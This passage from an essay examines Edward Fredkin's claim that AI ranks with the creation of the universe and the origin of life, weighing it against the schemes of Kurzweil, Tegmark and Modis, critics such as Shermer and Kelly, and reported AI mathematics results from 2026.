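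Kurzweil uses Fredkin's claim to explain to his audience why the growth in computing power should matter. The growth curve can't show this, because it is at best evidence of when a machine will have as much computing power as a brain. Kurzweil comes closest to defending the ranking near the end, when he coins the word "speciecentricity". He says people once felt special because the universe seemed to circle around them, and now they feel special because of their intelligence, which machines threaten. This resembles Fredkin's remark that humans needn't be the best in the universe. But people can be vain about their intelligence and still be right that a thinking machine is a smaller event than the origin of life.

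Some of the material in Kurzweil's 1995 talk was older. The talk ends with a line from Shakespeare about not knowing what we may become, which also opens *Our Concept of Ourselves*, a chapter of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. He may have been using the Fredkin passage for years too, though the shared line is only slight evidence of that. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) includes a section on the cellular automata of Wolfram and Fredkin, which credits Fredkin for his physics but not for the claim about the three events.

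### Epochs, stages and milestones

In the same book, Kurzweil gives a longer list, dividing history into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally a universe that "wakes up" as intelligence spreads through its matter. Each epoch uses the methods of the one before to create the next, as when DNA led to brains, which then made tools possible. The scheme doesn't depend on digital physics. He notes that whether matter is ultimately digital is controversial, and says that atoms store information either way. AI has no epoch to itself, but grows out of the fourth and becomes part of the fifth.

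sive.rs' *Life 3.0*, a reader's notes on the book by the physicist Max Tegmark, gives a scheme with only three stages. Tegmark defines life as a process that can keep its complexity and replicate, and he sorts it by how much of itself it can design. Bacteria are Life 1.0, since evolution shapes both their bodies and their behaviour. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn languages and skills, which Tegmark counts as designing their own software. Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well. This is close to what Fredkin told the BBC, that AI is a very different kind of life. The creation of the universe isn't one of Tegmark's stages, and what he counts as the big change is a gain in self-design, which a machine doesn't achieve just by being clever.

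The physicist Theodore Modis is the only one of the three to put numbers on importance. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, returns to 28 milestones that he had distilled two decades earlier from thirteen sources. They run from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone:

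importance = added complexity × years until the next milestone

Nobody can measure the added complexity directly, so Modis assumes that all 28 milestones are about equally important and infers how much complexity each added from the time until the next one. The shorter that time, the larger the gain. By his dates, 1.9 billion years passed between the origin of life and the first cells with nuclei, while only 45 years separate the cluster around the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA from the internet. By this method, the mid-century cluster added about 42 million times as much complexity as the origin of life did.

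Modis's analysis isn't evidence for Fredkin's claim, because the Big Bang, the origin of life and the internet come out equal only by an assumption he made at the start. The 42 million is an awkward consequence of that assumption. He admits that someone may object to putting the Big Bang on the same list as farming, and replies that dropping the first two milestones barely changes his curves. That reply defends the shape of the curves but doesn't show that the events are equal.

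Modis's formula also can't score the latest milestone, because nobody yet knows when the next one will come, and the same would be true of AI. Modis expects the next milestone around 2033 and suggests that AI might share it with robotics, nanotechnology, bioengineering and a human mission to Mars, much as the car shared one with radio and the aeroplane. Kurzweil had used the same milestones as evidence of an approaching singularity. Modis answers that an exponential trend would have produced five more between 2009 and 2021, and that he has seen none. This argument is weakened by the fact that Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone.

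Nothing suggests that Kurzweil, Tegmark or Modis took his scheme from Fredkin, although Kurzweil had certainly known about the ranking for years when his book came out. None of their schemes ranks AI as one of just three events in all of history, as Fredkin did.

### Four senses of importance

Whether the three events are equally important depends on what "important" means. Fredkin never defined the word, and it could mean at least four things: how much later events depend on something, how different in kind it is from what came before, what it has done so far, and what it may do in the future.

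If events are ranked by which ones depend on which, AI does not rank with the other two. Life needed a universe, and AI needed both a universe and living engineers, but neither of the earlier events needed AI. Someone could answer that all three events are equally necessary for anything AI goes on to produce. That is also true of the first stars, the first brains and the transistor, so it gives no reason to limit the list to three.

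Fredkin's ranking holds up much better if the criterion is novelty in kind. Life was the first thing on Earth to store a description of itself and use it to make copies, and until computers, all thinking on Earth took place in bodies that evolution had built. In a passage from *A New Cosmogony* quoted by Synytsia, Fredkin says that future AI would be "qualitatively different in intellectual capability" from humans. But in the same passage he puts whatever may have created the universe in a different class from both human intelligence and any AI on Earth.

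The case from novelty has two problems. First, brains were thinking long before computers existed, so Fredkin would have to say that machine thought will be a new kind of thought, not just faster. Second, calling AI a kind of life does little to distinguish it. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006*, a history and forecast of the field, points out that cars are alive by most of the definitions that artificial life researchers offer. Cars evolve and multiply, and they need factories to do it, but animals need a complicated environment too. A machine that designed and built its own successors would pass Tegmark's stricter test, which no car does, and might well be as new as the first cell. The creation of the universe is harder to compare, because novelty is a difference from what came before, and nobody knows what, if anything, came before the universe.

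AI's effects so far are much smaller than those of life, which has filled the air with oxygen and covered most of the planet. Life has had about four billion years to do this, while AI has existed for about seventy. Adjusting for age would favor AI, since life probably had little visible effect in its first seventy years. But that would compare the speed of the effects rather than their size, and by that standard the smartphone also outranks the first cell.

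That leaves future effects, which Fredkin seems to have had in mind, since he talks about possibilities in the film. In Kurzweil's last epoch, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter to compute as well as possible. If anything like that happened, the arrival of AI would matter on a cosmic scale, though it still wouldn't affect everything the Big Bang produced. The expansion of space has already put many distant galaxies out of reach of anything limited to the speed of light, and Kurzweil concedes that getting around that limit is highly speculative.

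Living things built AI, so its future effects are also effects of life and of the creation of the universe. An event can't lead to more than its causes do, so AI could equal the other two only if nearly everything that matters about them comes through AI. Suppose all the value there will ever be adds up to 100 units. If 99 of them come through AI, then at least 99 come through life and all 100 through the universe, and the three events are equal for practical purposes. They would not be equal if only 20 units came through AI.

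The figure of 99 is more believable if one agrees with Tegmark that a universe nobody experienced would be "merely a gigantic waste of space", since the stars then count for little apart from the minds that enjoy them. It would also have to be true that most minds, or most of the good in their lives, will exist because of AI. Tegmark gives a reason for doubt, since he thinks that if the machines that settle the galaxy are not conscious, whatever they build will be meaningless, however impressive it looks. But the ranking could be right even if AI turns out badly. An AI that wiped out humanity and everything humanity might have become would be important because of what it destroyed, so Fredkin could consistently rank AI this high and be frightened of it.

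### What the list leaves out

If 99 units of value come through AI, then at least 99 also come through brains, language and writing, since nobody could have built a computer without them. By that reasoning, they belong on the list as much as AI does. Kurzweil gives brains a whole epoch, and Modis has separate milestones for spoken language, modern humans and writing. Schmidhuber calls writing the most important invention of recorded history, because it made recorded history possible. Tegmark uses mice, which he rates as Life 1.1, to show why language matters. They can learn, but most of what they learn is lost when they die because they have no language to pass it on.

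Fredkin saw little difference between human and ape brains, which may explain why his ranking omits the human brain. It doesn't explain why the ranking omits language, which let brains much like an ape's accumulate knowledge for thousands of years.

He could also say that language and writing developed within life and so belong to his second event. But living things made AI too, so the same reasoning would place AI in the second event, at least while it depends on people for its chips, power and repairs. The objection therefore succeeds for now. It would be much weaker if machines could maintain themselves and build their successors without help, because AI would then be a separate line of descent, which writing never was.

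### The greatest event in one's own time

The science writer Michael Shermer (2012) says in *In the Year 9595* that his "baloney-detection alarm" goes off whenever a prophet expects the biggest thing ever to happen to humanity within the prophet's own lifetime. He would like to hear a futurist, for once, predict it for the year 7510. In support, he appeals to the Copernican principle that we are not special.

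Schmidhuber has the same suspicion about himself. He noticed that the turning points of history seem to come at intervals that keep halving. He counts back from about 2040 in 80-year lifetimes and puts agriculture 128 lifetimes earlier, writing 64, ancient Greek democracy 32, and so on down to the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. Intervals that halve forever add up to a finite length, so history appears to converge on 2040. He tells readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963, would very much like to see the convergence, and shouldn't expect to live long past 2040.

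He also offers an explanation that doesn't require convergence. Perhaps human memory and history books give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they go. One chapter might cover the last 40 years, the next the 80 years before that, and the next the 160 years before that. To a historian working this way in 1500, events would have seemed to speed up towards 1500.

This is a problem for Kurzweil's charts. He argues that the acceleration doesn't depend on his choice of events because it appears in fifteen different lists. But modern authors compiled all of them, looking back from roughly the same moment, and would share the same bias. Fredkin's claim is less affected, because three events are too few to show a trend and the first two are billions of years old, so recent memory can't explain why he chose them. It could easily explain the third, though, and he had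 spent his career in the field he was promoting.

Still, a suspicious motive doesn't make a claim false, and if a very great event does happen, somebody will be alive to see it. Shermer's own column shows the risk of relying on the principle too much. He thought AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence, an estimate that now looks much too long, less than fifteen years later.

The Copernican principle raises a different difficulty for Fredkin. The creation of the universe happened everywhere, while the other two events, as far as anyone knows, happened on one planet. If other civilisations exist, some may have built thinking machines long ago, in which case AI on Earth would be only a local event. Kurzweil addresses this in a section of his book on why we are probably alone in the universe. Fredkin needs a similar argument if he means AI on Earth.

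### Is there a ceiling?

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) attacked the idea of superintelligence in *Wired*, and his objections bear on how much AI could ever do. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version on his site The Technium, he argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can increase. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by cleverness. He also sees no evidence that intelligence can increase without limit. Temperature and speed have limits, so he suggests that intelligence may have one too, and that it could be close to the human level.

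The ranking doesn't need infinite intelligence. In the *Epilogue* to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that intelligence will become vast but still appears to have a limit. Tegmark puts the physical limit on computing about 33 orders of magnitude beyond existing machines. More computing isn't the same as more intelligence, as Kelly would point out, but hardware clearly has a lot of room to improve. Kelly's first point may even help Fredkin. Although Kelly thinks "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, he makes a good case that AI will be new in kind. He expects it to produce ways of thinking that exist nowhere in biology, just as engineers learned to fly with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping.

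His criticism of "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back, is more damaging. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age from the existing literature alone, because the necessary data aren't there yet, and collecting them takes experiments that can run no faster than the biological processes they study. If he is right, Fredkin's "matter of hours" is doubtful. The ranking is less affected, since life took billions of years to become impressive and AI could also develop slowly.

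### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Fredkin told the BBC that AI had possibilities for intellectual achievement "that are hard for us to imagine". By late 2026, AI had produced results that could be compared with that forecast.

One of them concerns multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, called matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion steps and n to the power 9/4 is a billion, ignoring constant factors, which can be large.

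Another result is in topology, the study of shapes that can stretch without tearing. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres. These can be stretched to match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere if creases are allowed, but not smoothly.

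The answer 9/4 was hard to imagine for the many people who expected 2, but the question was old, and outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method for themselves. Exotic spheres weren't a new idea either, since John Milnor had found them in seven dimensions in 1956. In both cases people had imagined the achievement but couldn't manage it. Fredkin's forecast was right in the sense that AI has gone beyond what the best human experts had done. A stronger reading would require AI to answer questions that nobody had thought of asking, or to find answers that nobody can follow, and neither result does that.

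The results make Kelly's suggestion that the limit might be us less plausible, at least in mathematics. They also make it easier to believe that AI will have large effects in future, and Fredkin's ranking is most plausible if importance is judged by those effects. They are much weaker evidence that the effects will be large enough to justify the ranking. Mathematicians need no laboratory or samples, so Kelly's complaint about thinkism applies least to mathematics. To rank with the origin of life, AI would have to change the physical world on a similar scale, and a proof about matrices is little evidence that it can.
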